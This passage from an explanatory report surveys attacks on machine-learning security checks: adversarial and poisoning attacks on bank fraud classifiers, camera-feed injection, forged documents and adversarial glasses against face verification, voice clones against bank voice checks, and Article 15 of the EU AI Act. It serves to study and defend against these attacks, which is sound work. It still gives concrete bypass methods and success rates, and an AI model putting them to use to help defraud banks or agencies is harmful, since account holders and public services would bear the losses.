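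The researchers therefore also ran an attack that corrected the record after every step, and a version of it limited to the fields a fraudster controls. Both used gradients, which boosted trees don't have, so the benchmark results can't be used to rank trees against networks under these more realistic conditions. The table shows how many valid altered records changed the neural network's classification, averaged over three runs.

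| Data | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Records corrected during the attack | Corrected, and only controllable fields changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Loan applications | 3.7 | 2,071 | 2,832.3 |

The last restriction almost eliminated the attack on payments but did nothing to stop the attack on loans. Zeng and colleagues explain that the payment model relied largely on fields that the payment platform controls, while the loan model relied on information that applicants supply themselves. The number for loans rose because every altered record was now valid. Before the restriction, only about 73 percent of the altered records that changed the verdict were valid. The counts include verdicts changed in either direction, so some of these records were harmless cases that the network now flagged.

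This result supports the idea that a bank is safest when it relies on information that a thief can't edit. It seems to contradict FRAUD-RLA, which got past neural networks by changing only the features it controlled. The results probably differ because Zeng and colleagues allowed numerical values to move by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, while FRAUD-RLA could pick any amount that the rules permitted. A thief doesn't need to keep a payment close to an original, so the 4.3 figure probably understates the risk.

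In the same benchmark, adversarial training raised the neural network's score under the most realistic attack from 0.105 to 0.316 on loans and from 0.412 to 0.453 on online payments. Limiting extreme input values didn't help. The researchers used the same type of attack for training and testing, so these gains may not carry over to other attacks, as the hardened malware detectors showed.

### Neural networks that read a payment history

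Banks have also adopted larger neural networks that process a customer's payments in order, much as a language model processes words. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, tested such networks on customer data from three large financial institutions. The networks predicted customers' age groups, whether customers would leave the bank, and whether they would default on a loan, rather than whether a payment was fraudulent.

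The attacker trained a surrogate model on separate data and used it to choose the merchant type and amount for a few payments. In some versions of the attack, the attacker could only add payments at the end of the history, because past records can't be altered. Changing or adding about two payments fooled the networks at least 80 percent of the time, even when the sums were small. Adversarial training and a separate detector stopped most of the attacks, but not one that used a language model to generate plausible payments.

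A loan applicant could carry out this attack with a couple of cheap purchases. The applicant knows the whole history, owns the card and risks nothing if an attempt fails. If the card is stolen, each added purchase is itself a fraud that the bank may refuse. The results therefore show that a long history doesn't make a neural network robust, but they don't show that a card thief could exploit the weakness as easily.

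### What an attempt costs

Criminals who buy stolen card numbers in bulk often make small purchases to find out which cards still work, a practice known as card testing. The same payments could in principle show an attacker what the classifier accepts. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) describes an attack in which a criminal compromises a number of cards, makes many payments and learns from the responses. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, one of whom worked at the payment company Worldline, suggest this might work against an outdated system if the attacker has enough cards, but they don't cite a documented campaign.

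The attacker learns at once whether the bank has accepted a payment, which helps, but the result is hard to interpret. The bank may refuse a payment because the card has been cancelled or the account is empty, which reveals nothing about the classifier. An accepted payment isn't a reliable sign of success either, since an investigator may look at it later and block the card. Lunghi and colleagues add that automatic checks limit how often a criminal can use each card, and that banks update their models as customers' habits change. A pattern that took weeks to find may therefore stop working before the attacker uses it.

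A large supply of cards weakens most of these protections. An attacker who uses each card only once doesn't have to wait to see whether the bank blocks it, and can finish before the model changes. The question is then whether the cards pay for themselves. If a card costs k and a share s of payments succeeds, a thief who makes one payment per card breaks even when the average successful payment is worth

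v = k / s.

Suppose a stolen card costs $10. In the simulated FRAUD-RLA test, ordinary frauds against the random forest succeed 18 percent of the time, so each success has to bring in about $56 to cover the cost of the cards. The learned attack lowers this to $36. Against the neural network, it lowers the figure from $53 to just over $10. A thief can buy much more than this with a working card, so the cost of failed attempts alone would not deter a large operation. Failed attempts do matter to someone with only a handful of cards, who may lose them all before learning anything.

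Criminals could also use stolen cards to poison a bank's fraud model. Banks retrain their models on recent payments, and Carminati and colleagues suggest that frauds which pass as legitimate could gradually shift the model in the criminal's favour. A bank processes so many payments that even a large gang would struggle to add enough false examples, according to the 2023 paper by Lunghi and colleagues, although fewer would be needed if the model gives extra weight to the newest data. Card payments also have a safeguard that spam filters lack, because cardholders have good reason to report purchases they don't recognise, and the bank can then correct the labels.

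## Face verification for accounts and public services

Many banks and public agencies let people open an account or claim a benefit from home. The applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software checks whether both show the same living person. Criminals in China and the United States got past such checks on a large scale. A group in China disguised the source of a video, and a man in the United States used fake driving licences, so neither had to defeat the face comparison itself.

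### Four checks

Most services use the applicant's phone to take the pictures and a server to check them. The server has no other view of the applicant, so the checks depend on the images actually coming from the phone's camera. A liveness check looks for signs that the camera filmed a living person and not a photograph, a mask or a screen. Active liveness checks require the applicant to do something, such as nod or blink, while passive ones don't. The system then compares the selfie with the photograph on the applicant's identity document, or with one the government already holds. A document check tests whether the document is genuine.

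To pass face verification, an attacker only has to defeat the checks that would expose the particular attack, even if all the others work correctly. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023) reports that earlier studies examined whether the learned models withstand adversarial attacks, but that the design of the verification procedure around them received much less study.

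Running the models on the phone would let an attacker change them. According to MITRE ATLAS, Microsoft researchers in 2021 found 54 Android apps with neural networks in which an attacker could plant a backdoor. Some of the apps used these networks for face authentication.

### From two faces to one score

To compare two faces, a neural network converts each into a vector, here a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. In training, the network learns to give similar vectors to pictures of the same person and different vectors to pictures of different people. The system then measures how similar the two vectors are, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

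s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. In an invented example with only three numbers per face, the document photograph gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the applicant's selfie gives (0.8, 0.6, 0), so their similarity is 0.96. A stranger's selfie gives (0, 0.6, 0.8), and its similarity to the document photograph is 0.48. With a threshold of 0.5, the service admits only the applicant, but with a threshold of 0.4 it admits both.

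A high score admits the applicant, so raising the threshold makes the system stricter. NIST defines the false match rate (FMR) as the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold T. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that score below it. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) writes both as functions of the threshold:

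FMR(T) = P(s ≥ T | different people)

FNMR(T) = P(s < T | same person)

The next table shows the trade-off for a hypothetical service with 100,000 genuine applicants and 1,000 impostors. Each impostor shows a stolen document and their own face.

| Threshold | FMR | FNMR | Impostors admitted | Genuine applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1% | 0.2% | 10 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1% | 1 | 1,000 |
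| 0.6 | 0.01% | 5% | 0.1 on average | 5,000 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 keeps out about one more impostor but turns away 4,000 more genuine applicants, each of whom must try again or wait for staff. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what one impostor can steal.

A thief with several stolen documents can choose the one whose photo looks most like them, but the table's figures are based on the assumption that impostors resemble their victims no more than any two strangers do. In the US Department of Homeland Security's Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), a test of commercial systems, the median system's false match rate was about 11 times higher when the impostor and the victim were demographically similar, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. With an 11-fold increase, the invented service would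 admit 11 of the 1,000 impostors at a threshold of 0.5.

Face comparison was nevertheless the strongest part of the systems in that test. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of 16 systems met all the minimum requirements for face comparison and five met stricter goals. Some of the others had trouble with an early step, cropping the face out of the document. A system from the company Paravision also kept its false match rate below 0.01 percent against similar-looking impostors.

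### What each attack has to defeat

Attacks on face verification differ mainly in what the software receives.

| Attack | What the software receives | What has to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack | A camera picture of a mask, photograph or screen | The liveness check |
| Feed injection | A picture or video that did not come from the phone's camera | The assumption that the camera is real, and usually the liveness check |
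| Adversarial example | A camera picture of the attacker's face with a calculated pattern on it | The face comparison |
| Forged document | An honest selfie and a false document with the same face | The document check |

Feed injection, which replaces the picture from a phone's camera, makes adversarial examples largely unnecessary. The attacker can send the victim's own face, and the comparison will correctly report a match. Allison Bishop made a similar argument about driverless cars.

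### False invoices in Shanghai

China's State Taxation Administration issues invoices to track payments and detect tax evasion. From 2018, two people named Wu and Zhou got past the face check of a government-run identity platform so that a shell company could issue false invoices, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, which The Star (2021) reprinted on 31 March. The pair bought personal data and high-definition photographs on an online black market. An app turned the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. A specially prepared phone then sent the platform these videos instead of images from its own camera.

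Prosecutors in the city's Hongkou district put the value of the invoices at 500 million yuan ($76.2 million). MITRE ATLAS lists $77 million as the amount the pair collected, which is probably a misunderstanding, because the seller of a false invoice doesn't earn the value printed on it. The newspaper reports only that the group made millions of yuan.

The prosecutors later gave a somewhat different account of who did what, which Yuan (2021) reports in *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件*. In what is evidently the same case, the people who beat the face check did so for the invoice fraudsters. They had also helped other customers get past the checks of apps for government services, security, payments and everyday purchases. They were held criminally liable for infringing citizens' personal information, but Yuan does not report what sentences they received.

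This was feed injection. The face comparison was correct, because the videos showed the people whose names the group was using. The liveness check wrongly accepted an animated photograph, but it isn't clear whether that check was a trained classifier or a set of handwritten rules for recognising a nod. It is also unclear whether the same video would have passed if the group had played it on a screen in front of a working camera. The reports don't mention any alteration designed to mislead a model.

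A liveness check can require movements in a random order, which a prerecorded video can't match. Face-swapping software weakens this protection, because the attacker can perform the movements live while the software replaces the attacker's face with the victim's.

Later Chinese cases involved much less money. A court in Nanjing tried a man named Fu who had illegally obtained the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software against a financial platform, according to a report by the state broadcaster CCTV in the AI Incident Database's *Can “AI face-changing” bypass facial recognition defenses?* (2025). According to a machine-written summary, OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025), he got into 23 accounts, took 15,996 yuan and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison.

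In Changsha, a student used AI-generated face videos to reset victims' payment passwords. He also needed the victims' authentication codes, so fooling the face check was not enough by itself. Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo* reports that he was sentenced to one year and ten months and fined 3,000 yuan.

The largest individual loss in these reports was 430,000 yuan (about $60,000), stolen from a Beijing resident in June 2021. A caller posing as a police officer persuaded her to move money into a new bank account, and scammers emptied it within minutes. Transfers were supposed to require face verification, according to Caixin's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022).

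Court cases can't show how common such fraud is, because they include only people the police caught. No official body seems to publish the share of account applications that contain a synthetic face. Companies that sell detection software do, but they profit from high figures and usually count everything their own product flagged, including false positives.

### A man in a wig

By October 2020, California's Employment Development Department was using a private company, ID.me, to verify people who claimed unemployment benefits. Between then and December 2021, Eric Jaklitsch of New Jersey filed at least 180 false claims using stolen names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. He sought more than $7.5 million and caused losses of at least $3.4 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*. He was sentenced in May 2023 for this fraud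 and a separate one involving pandemic business loans.

Jaklitsch forged driving licences with the victims' details and photographs of himself in wigs. He then wore the matching wig in each selfie, as MITRE ATLAS describes. The liveness check correctly detected a living person, and the face comparison correctly matched his selfie to the photograph on the licence. Even a flawless face comparison would have let him through. The document check failed by accepting the forged licences.

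A classifier may have made that mistake, since the ATLAS entry cites an ID.me paper about checking documents with AI. But neither ATLAS nor the prosecutors describe any attempt to exploit a model's weaknesses. The forgeries only had to look good enough, and they evidently did, because the department approved about 68 of the first 78 claims investigators attributed to him, according to FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig*.

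He looked the same in those 78 claims whatever the victim's age or sex, according to an affidavit quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Zookeeper, Chauffeur Among 78 Phony IDs Used By Man In Benefits Scam*. A rule that compared the face with the birth date and sex on the licence might have caught some of them.

A search for the same face under other names would have been more effective, but it needs a much stricter threshold than comparing two pictures. If a service compares each new face with N stored ones, the expected number of innocent lookalikes per applicant is

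N × FMR.

With a million stored faces and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, every honest applicant would match about 100 strangers. To raise a false alarm for only one applicant in 100, the service would need a rate of 1 in 100 million. At that threshold it would miss many real duplicates too. Still, somebody who enrols 78 times gives the search so many chances that it would probably find at least one pair. (The difference between comparing two faces and searching many also matters in European law.)

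ID.me's own investigators eventually identified Jaklitsch and reported him to federal law enforcement. The company also faced presentation attacks. In a paper for state governments, ID.me showed masks that people had worn to try to steal pandemic benefits, and argued that the selfie check had stopped each of these people. The masks are good evidence that criminals try this method, but they can't show how often it works, because a mask that fooled the check would not be in the collection.

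Public agencies that rely on such checks need ways to measure how well the checks work. In *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (June 2025), the US Government Accountability Office concluded that the IRS, the federal tax agency, should strengthen its oversight of the identity checks that protect more than 30 online services.

### Printed spectacle frames

Adversarial examples are the only attack in the table that has to defeat the face comparison. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues showed that a person can wear one on a pair of glasses. Their main target was a 39-layer face recognition network, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). They calculated a coloured pattern for the frames that would make the network misidentify the wearer as somebody else, and they limited the search to patterns that a printer could reproduce. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For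 Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes how they printed the pattern, cut it out and stuck it to ordinary glasses. Lujo Bauer, one of the researchers, wore such frames to impersonate the actress Milla Jovovich. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) shows their pictures side by side.

The researchers also impersonated someone on a commercial system without knowing how it worked, which makes the result more relevant to criminals, who rarely have a service's parameters. But in the main experiment, the network matched a face to a name from a fixed list of people, whereas an identity service checks whether two pictures show the same person and also checks liveness and the document.

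*Invisible Mask* (2018) criticises the frames for being so conspicuous that bystanders would become suspicious, and for requiring a new pair for each target. Being conspicuous is a serious drawback at a guarded door, but it matters less to somebody at home with a phone, unless staff look at the pictures later. Needing a new pair for each target would be a bigger nuisance for someone like Jaklitsch, who kept the same appearance for at least 78 claims.

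Researchers later made the alterations less obvious or easier to change. Sharif and colleagues trained a neural network on real spectacle designs to produce frames with more natural patterns. *Invisible Mask* used infrared light, which people can't see but many cameras record. *Face De-Identification* (2026) surveys other researchers' attempts with ordinary decorative stickers, printed face masks after the pandemic had made masks common, and patterns calculated for the three-dimensional shape of the face.

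Attackers can fool some face recognition systems by projecting light onto their own faces. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes a team that used an ordinary camera and projector to cast a calculated pattern onto the attacker's face. The team tested two open-source systems and one commercial system with 50 people and found all three vulnerable. The attack worked both with and without knowledge of the system. In *ProjAttacker*, Liu et al. (2025) added a simulation of how skin reflects the light and how a camera processes the picture, so that a pattern calculated on a computer still works on a real face.

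MITRE's AI Red Team, a group that attacks systems to test them, also used a physical alteration to make a commercial face identification service mistake one person for another, so the weakness isn't confined to research models. There seems to be no public test in which someone wore such a pattern through a complete identity check, including liveness. A liveness check might well flag a coloured pattern of light on a face, or it might have an adversarial weakness of its own.

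Criminals have had little reason to find out. The Shanghai group needed photographs and a prepared phone, and Jaklitsch needed wigs and forged licences, so neither had to calculate anything. Phishers similarly used blurred logos.

### How well liveness and document checks work

A liveness check can err by accepting an attack or by rejecting a genuine user. Homeland Security measured both kinds of error for six active and 12 passive systems in a later phase of RIVR. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives detailed results for three of the better systems. The department kept the vendors anonymous, but two identified themselves.

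| System | Type | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Idemia | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Unnamed | Active | 0% | About 6% |

Of the 12 passive systems, eight met the requirement for letting genuine users through, but only Paravision's met the requirement for stopping attacks. Of the six active systems, only two met the requirement for genuine users and three met the one for attacks. Vendors of passive checks apparently chose thresholds that avoid inconveniencing customers, as the operators of mail scanners and antivirus products do. These vendors also market their checks as convenient. Paravision's check took 2.3 seconds, while Idemia's took users 23 seconds on average.

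Even a 1.7 percent success rate can be too high if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have a 16 percent chance of passing Paravision's check at least once in ten attempts, and a 58 percent chance in 50. Repeated attempts with the same mask aren't independent, since a mask that fails once will probably fail again. But a service should still limit the number of attempts, which is easier for it than for an antivirus product.

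Document checks did worst. One system wrongly rejected only 0.6 percent of genuine documents but accepted 13.8 percent of false ones, according to Biometric Update. A second accepted just under 5.7 percent of false documents, which met that requirement, but it failed another. A third rejected more than 97 percent of genuine documents and accepted over 10 percent of false ones, so it was more likely to accept a false document than a genuine one.

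These error rates matter most for an attack like Jaklitsch's, where only the document check can expose the fraud. If somebody submitted 180 forged licences to the system with the 13.8 percent rate, about 25 would pass. The number for real forgeries could be higher or lower, depending on how closely they resemble the ones in the test. Even an excellent liveness check and face comparison would not reduce the number that pass, as long as the forger's own face is on the licence.

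### Protecting the camera feed

A liveness check that stops every mask may still accept an injected video. In a recent test documented by MITRE ATLAS, researchers at the company iProov replaced a phone's camera feed with a face-swapped video and passed a mobile identity check under the victim's name. They worked in a test environment, according to Mitchell (2025), *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*. iProov sells face verification, so it has an interest in showing that rival checks fail. Still, its method is close to the one the Shanghai group used years earlier, except that iProov swapped the faces live instead of using a finished video.

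Standards for testing this weakness are recent. On 13 October 2024, the European standards body CEN approved a specification for detecting injected biometric data. The approval was provisional and for an initial three years, and after two years CEN would ask its members whether to make it a full European standard (CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024)). The same month, the French standards body AFNOR proposed an international equivalent, and ISO/IEC members had until 24 December to vote on it (ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024)).

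The 2026 edition of CEN's specification also requires laboratories to test whether the system still recognises legitimate users. Otherwise a vendor could pass by rejecting everybody. The specification doesn't cover the evaluation of cryptographic hardware in the phone, or presentation attacks, which have their own international standard. A certificate for resisting one kind of attack is therefore not evidence that a system resists the other.

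The most direct remedy may be a camera that signs each picture with a secret key that no app can read. The server could then reject any video that came from elsewhere, however convincing the face. Zhang (2024), in *安全摄像头的探索与实践*, presents work on such a camera by IIFAA, an industry alliance that the payment company Ant Group founded in 2015 with Huawei, Alibaba and others. The alliance says 1.6 billion devices already use its identity technology, but that figure covers logging in with a face or fingerprint, not secure cameras.

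A secure camera would have stopped the Shanghai videos from entering through the prepared phone. But it would also sign a picture of a mask or a screen, so the service would still need a liveness check. As long as the service accepts phones without such a camera, an attacker can use one.

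## Voice verification by telephone

Some banks and public agencies let callers prove their identity by speaking a sentence. In 2023, journalists used clones of their own voices to get past the checks at Lloyds Bank in Britain and Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency. Both institutions still offer these checks. Telephone services have no equivalent of the secure camera that may one day protect face verification, because a caller can use any phone, or a computer that plays a sound file straight into the call.

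### Voiceprint, score and detector

A customer enrols by repeating a phrase a few times, and software converts the recordings into a voiceprint, a numerical summary of features that depend on the shape of the vocal tract and on accent, rhythm and pronunciation. On later calls, the customer gives a customer number or other details and speaks again. The software compares the new sample with the stored voiceprint and calculates a similarity score. In Voice ID, Amazon's product for call centres, the operator could set the lowest acceptable score anywhere from 0 to 100, according to AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration*.

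A good clone gets a high score because it resembles the customer. Many systems therefore add a detector, a second classifier trained to distinguish live human speech from synthetic or recorded speech. Amazon's product eventually had one too, with its own score from 0 to 100 (AWS's *VoiceSpoofingRisk*). Some systems also ask for a random phrase and use speech recognition to check the words. If s is the similarity score, r the detector's risk score, and T and R their thresholds, such a system admits a caller only when

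s ≥ T, r ≤ R and the words match.

Asking callers to say a random phrase stops old recordings but not software that imitates the customer's voice on demand. Random movements in a face check have the same limitation. Lloyds and Centrelink instead use one fixed phrase for all customers and publish it on their websites.

An attacker can also fool the voice comparison without any software. Biometric Update's *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system* describes how a BBC reporter's non-identical twin got into the reporter's HSBC account in 2017 by imitating his voice. A synthetic-speech detector would not have helped, because the twin was speaking live.

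### What the telephone removes

A digital recording consists of measurements taken many times a second. It can represent frequencies only up to half that rate:

highest frequency = measurements per second / 2.

A recording with 16,000 measurements a second covers frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. Telephone networks typically use 8,000 measurements a second, which removes everything above 4,000 hertz, and they re-encode the rest. Callers remain easy to understand because most of the energy in speech is at lower frequencies. But a detector relies on faint traces of the software that made the speech, and the telephone network can remove or distort them.

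Kassis and Hengartner, in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), measured how telephone transmission affects detectors of synthetic speech. Of the 14 detectors they collected, only eight worked well enough on telephone audio to be worth testing. Seven of these accepted about 2 to 3 percent of ordinary synthetic samples at full quality and 8 to 14 percent by telephone. The eighth, WAV2VEC, which was designed for telephone calls and trained on noisy recordings, accepted less than 2 percent in both conditions.

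### Six attempts

The experiment was mainly meant to test detectors against synthetic speech that the researchers had altered to hide its machine origin. The black-box attack used the same alterations against every detector. Altering a sample took about four seconds, fast enough to respond to a random phrase. The researchers assumed that the system would allow three or six attempts.

The researchers used 474 synthetic samples in the voices of 48 people and combined the detectors with five voice-comparison systems, including Amazon's Voice ID, which had no detector of its own at the time. When they phoned a call centre they had set up, Voice ID accepted 69 percent of the unaltered samples and 65 percent of the altered ones, so an attacker did not need to alter the cloned voice. After the researchers reported this, Amazon added a detector, which they did not test.

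The table shows how well Voice ID would have performed with five of the research detectors. The second column gives each detector's equal error rate on a standard test, which is its error rate at the threshold where its false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. WAV2VEC's figure comes from a newer, harder version of the test.

| Detector combined with Voice ID | Error rate on standard test | Unaltered speech, six attempts | Altered speech, three attempts | Altered speech, six attempts |
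|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSNet | 1.6% | 9% | 79% | 96% |
| MCG | 1.8% | 4% | 72% | 92% |
| AASIST-L | 1.0% | 3% | 27% | 46% |
| WAV2VEC | 0.8% | 9% | 9% | 16% |
| LCNN | 5.1% | 4% | 5% | 10% |

LCNN had the highest error rate of all 14 detectors on the standard test, yet it resisted the attack best when combined with Voice ID. WAV2VEC did best with the other four comparison systems. SSNet was three times as accurate as LCNN on the standard test but offered almost no protection against the attack. A company that chose a detector by its test results could therefore easily have picked one that gave little protection.

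Altered speech succeeded between 10 and 99 percent of the time within six attempts, depending on the combination. Unaltered speech succeeded at most 22 percent of the time. The University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* attributes the 99 percent rate to less sophisticated systems, but the most vulnerable combination used the MCG detector, which had performed respectably on the standard test.

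The researchers calculated these rates from single attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of six succeeds is 47 percent. As with repeated attempts using one mask, the true figure may be lower, because clones of the same voice may share a flaw. This calculation also helps explain the results in GlobalSpec's *Waterloo team breaks voice authentication within six tries*, which reports success against Amazon Connect of 10 percent in one attempt and over 40 percent in under 30 seconds. Those numbers match the AASIST-L row, so they probably describe Amazon's voice comparison with a research detector added, rather than the product Amazon was selling.

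By telephone, WAV2VEC accepted 6 percent of the altered samples per attempt, compared with 12 percent at full quality. The other seven detectors accepted between 22 and 57 percent. Poor sound can remove some of the alterations, so it doesn't always help the attacker. Kassis and Hengartner suggest that banking apps could reduce sound to telephone quality and use a detector trained for it.

The experiment included no commercial detectors. The researchers contacted Aculab and ID R&D, which sell such detectors, but got no reply. ID R&D had won the 2019 detection contest with an error rate of 0.22 percent, lower than that of any detector in the experiment. The researchers chose the 474 samples for their quality after listening to a few thousand, so an attacker who chose less carefully would do worse.

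These percentages reflect older technology, since the synthetic voices came from 2019 software and most of the detectors dated from 2021 or earlier. Researchers have continued to attack systems that combine voice comparison with a detector, and *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (2025) presents another black-box attack. A detector from the company Veridas passed a laboratory test that required it to block every attack, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025). But the test used level 1 presentation attacks, the laboratory's easiest grade, and a caller can also inject sound directly into the line. There seems to be no public test from 2025 or 2026 of a named bank's telephone service.

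### Journalists call their banks

In February 2023, Joseph Cox uploaded about five minutes of his own speech to a free service from ElevenLabs and played the resulting clone to Lloyds Bank. Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* describes several failed attempts before the voice sounded natural enough. He also had to enter a date of birth. He then had access to the account's balances and a list of recent transactions and transfers, but he did not report moving any money.

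Lloyds replied that it was deploying countermeasures against synthetic voices and had not seen anyone use one to defraud its customers. It said its Voice ID service (unrelated to Amazon's) had significantly reduced telephone banking fraud and was more secure than checking what a customer knows. It may be more secure, since criminals can buy leaked answers to security questions. But the other detail Cox needed, a date of birth, is often just as easy to find.

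A month later, a Guardian Australia journalist cloned his own voice with a free tool and four minutes of audio, according to Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud*. Pedestrian.TV's *Well Shit* reports that he used the clone and his customer reference number to get into his Centrelink self-service account. By the end of that February, 3.8 million Centrelink customers and more than 7.1 million Australian tax office customers had used voiceprints.

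Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*, updated on 9 November 2026, still assures Centrelink customers that the system can tell if somebody is impersonating them or using a recording. The 2023 clone is a counterexample. The agency may have improved the system since then, but its assurance doesn't mention a new detector or any test results.

In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, Vahl repeated the experiment for the BBC at Santander and Halifax in November 2024. The clone was made from a radio interview, and playing it through an ordinary iPad speaker was enough. Vahl called from her registered phone number, so a criminal would probably also have needed her unlocked phone. Santander said it had seen no fraud through voice ID and that it ran further checks depending on what the caller wanted to do. Halifax, which belongs to the same group as Lloyds, gave almost the same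 answer Lloyds had given Vice.

### A secret that everyone can hear

A password protects an account only while other people don't know it. Lloyds tells customers not to share their security numbers, but customers reveal their voices to everyone they speak to. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) state that biometric characteristics are not secrets, because others can often obtain them online or without consent.

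A customer can replace a stolen password within minutes. If criminals clone a customer's voice, the bank can delete the voiceprint, but the customer would have to enrol again with the same voice. NIST mentions techniques for revoking a stored biometric, although few are available. These would help if somebody stole the voiceprint data, but a good clone of the voice would match the replacement voiceprint too.

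Voice checks also become weaker without any effort by attackers, because companies keep improving speech software for audiobooks and videos. Kassis and Hengartner assumed an attacker would need about 15 minutes of the victim's speech, and Cox used five minutes. By November 2026, ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here’s what to do* was citing research by the security company McAfee in which three seconds produced an 85 percent match. The three figures aren't directly comparable, and an 85 percent match might not satisfy a bank, but all three are small amounts of speech for anyone who has given a talk or posted a video.

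Raising the similarity threshold helps only until cloned voices score as high as customers with a cold or a bad line. After that, any threshold that rejects the clones also rejects those customers. The system must then rely mostly on the detector to reject clones, and each improvement in speech software may remove some of the traces the detector uses.

### Suppliers leave, banks stay

Amazon stopped accepting new customers for its Voice ID in May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support. It recommended another voice-verification product, from Pindrop. *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that Google removed its Speaker ID product from its website in July 2025. The consultant Matt Smallman told Mitchell that both products lacked the synthetic-speech detection that leading banks need, and that the growing reputational risk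 made it easier for the companies to leave. Voice verification was also a marginal business for them, so voice cloning was probably only one of their reasons for leaving.

Smallman expected Microsoft's older product to be gone or very different within five years. In August 2026, Microsoft announced a new voice check for its current call-centre platform. Operators can combine this check with one-time passwords and security questions (Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026)), so each operator decides whether to rely on the voice alone.

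No bank seems to have announced that it has dropped voice verification because of cloning. Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* still invited customers to enrol in November 2026, and other banks have recently introduced voice checks. Soha's *Tin vui cho hàng triệu người dùng của một ngân hàng* (July 2026) reports that VietinBank in Vietnam did so on the grounds that nobody can copy a voice exactly. But an inexact clone can succeed if it scores above the threshold and gets past any detector. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports that bankers in the United States acknowledge the threat and are working on additional checks.

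NIST takes the strictest official position. In its July 2025 guidelines for US government services, it says voice comparison "SHALL NOT be used" to authenticate people. It permits other biometrics only together with a physical device, partly because false match rates don't account for deliberate impersonation. The guidelines don't bind private banks. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told Vice in 2023 that it would hold companies accountable for "shoddy practices" whatever technology they used, but its statement did not prohibit voice checks.

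OpenAI advised companies in 2024 to phase out voice-based authentication. Senapati's *From Voice to Device Biometrics*, a blog post for a company that sells an alternative, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2025 that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprints. His claim is fair for systems without a detector, such as the version of Amazon's product that Kassis and Hengartner tested. Published tests don't establish whether it is also true of systems with a current commercial detector.

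### Where the money was lost

There seems to be no documented case of a thief stealing money by fooling a bank's voice check with a cloned voice. The large recorded losses come from cloned voices that deceived people. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the Italian private bank Fideuram lost €95 million ($108 million) in 2026. ITPro describes a WhatsApp message in the name of the group's chief executive, followed by a call that imitated a lawyer's voice. According to Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions*, a Swiss businessman transferred several million francs after two weeks of calls from what sounded like a business partner.

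Lloyds and Santander's statements that they had seen no such fraud covered only cases they had traced to the voice check. A woman had told Vahl's programme that she trusted a caller claiming to be from her bank because he knew about her transactions. Cox had used a cloned voice to obtain the same kind of information from Lloyds. If a thief did this and then persuaded the customer to transfer the money, the bank would probably record a deceived customer rather than a failed voice check.

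## What the European AI Act requires of these systems

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to protect those systems against poisoned training data and inputs designed to deceive them. The requirement doesn't apply until December 2027. It won't cover most mail scanners, antivirus products, fraud detectors and identity checks, because the Act doesn't classify them as high-risk.

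### Article 15

Article 15 of the European AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it for as long as they are in use.

The article treats accidents and attacks separately. Its fourth paragraph requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by having a backup. If a system keeps learning after its release, the maker must also limit feedback loops, in which the system's biased outputs influence what it learns next.

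The fifth paragraph deals with outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change its outputs or performance. "Where appropriate", the maker must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which corrupts a ready-made component used in training
- "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake"
- attacks on confidentiality
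- flaws in the model

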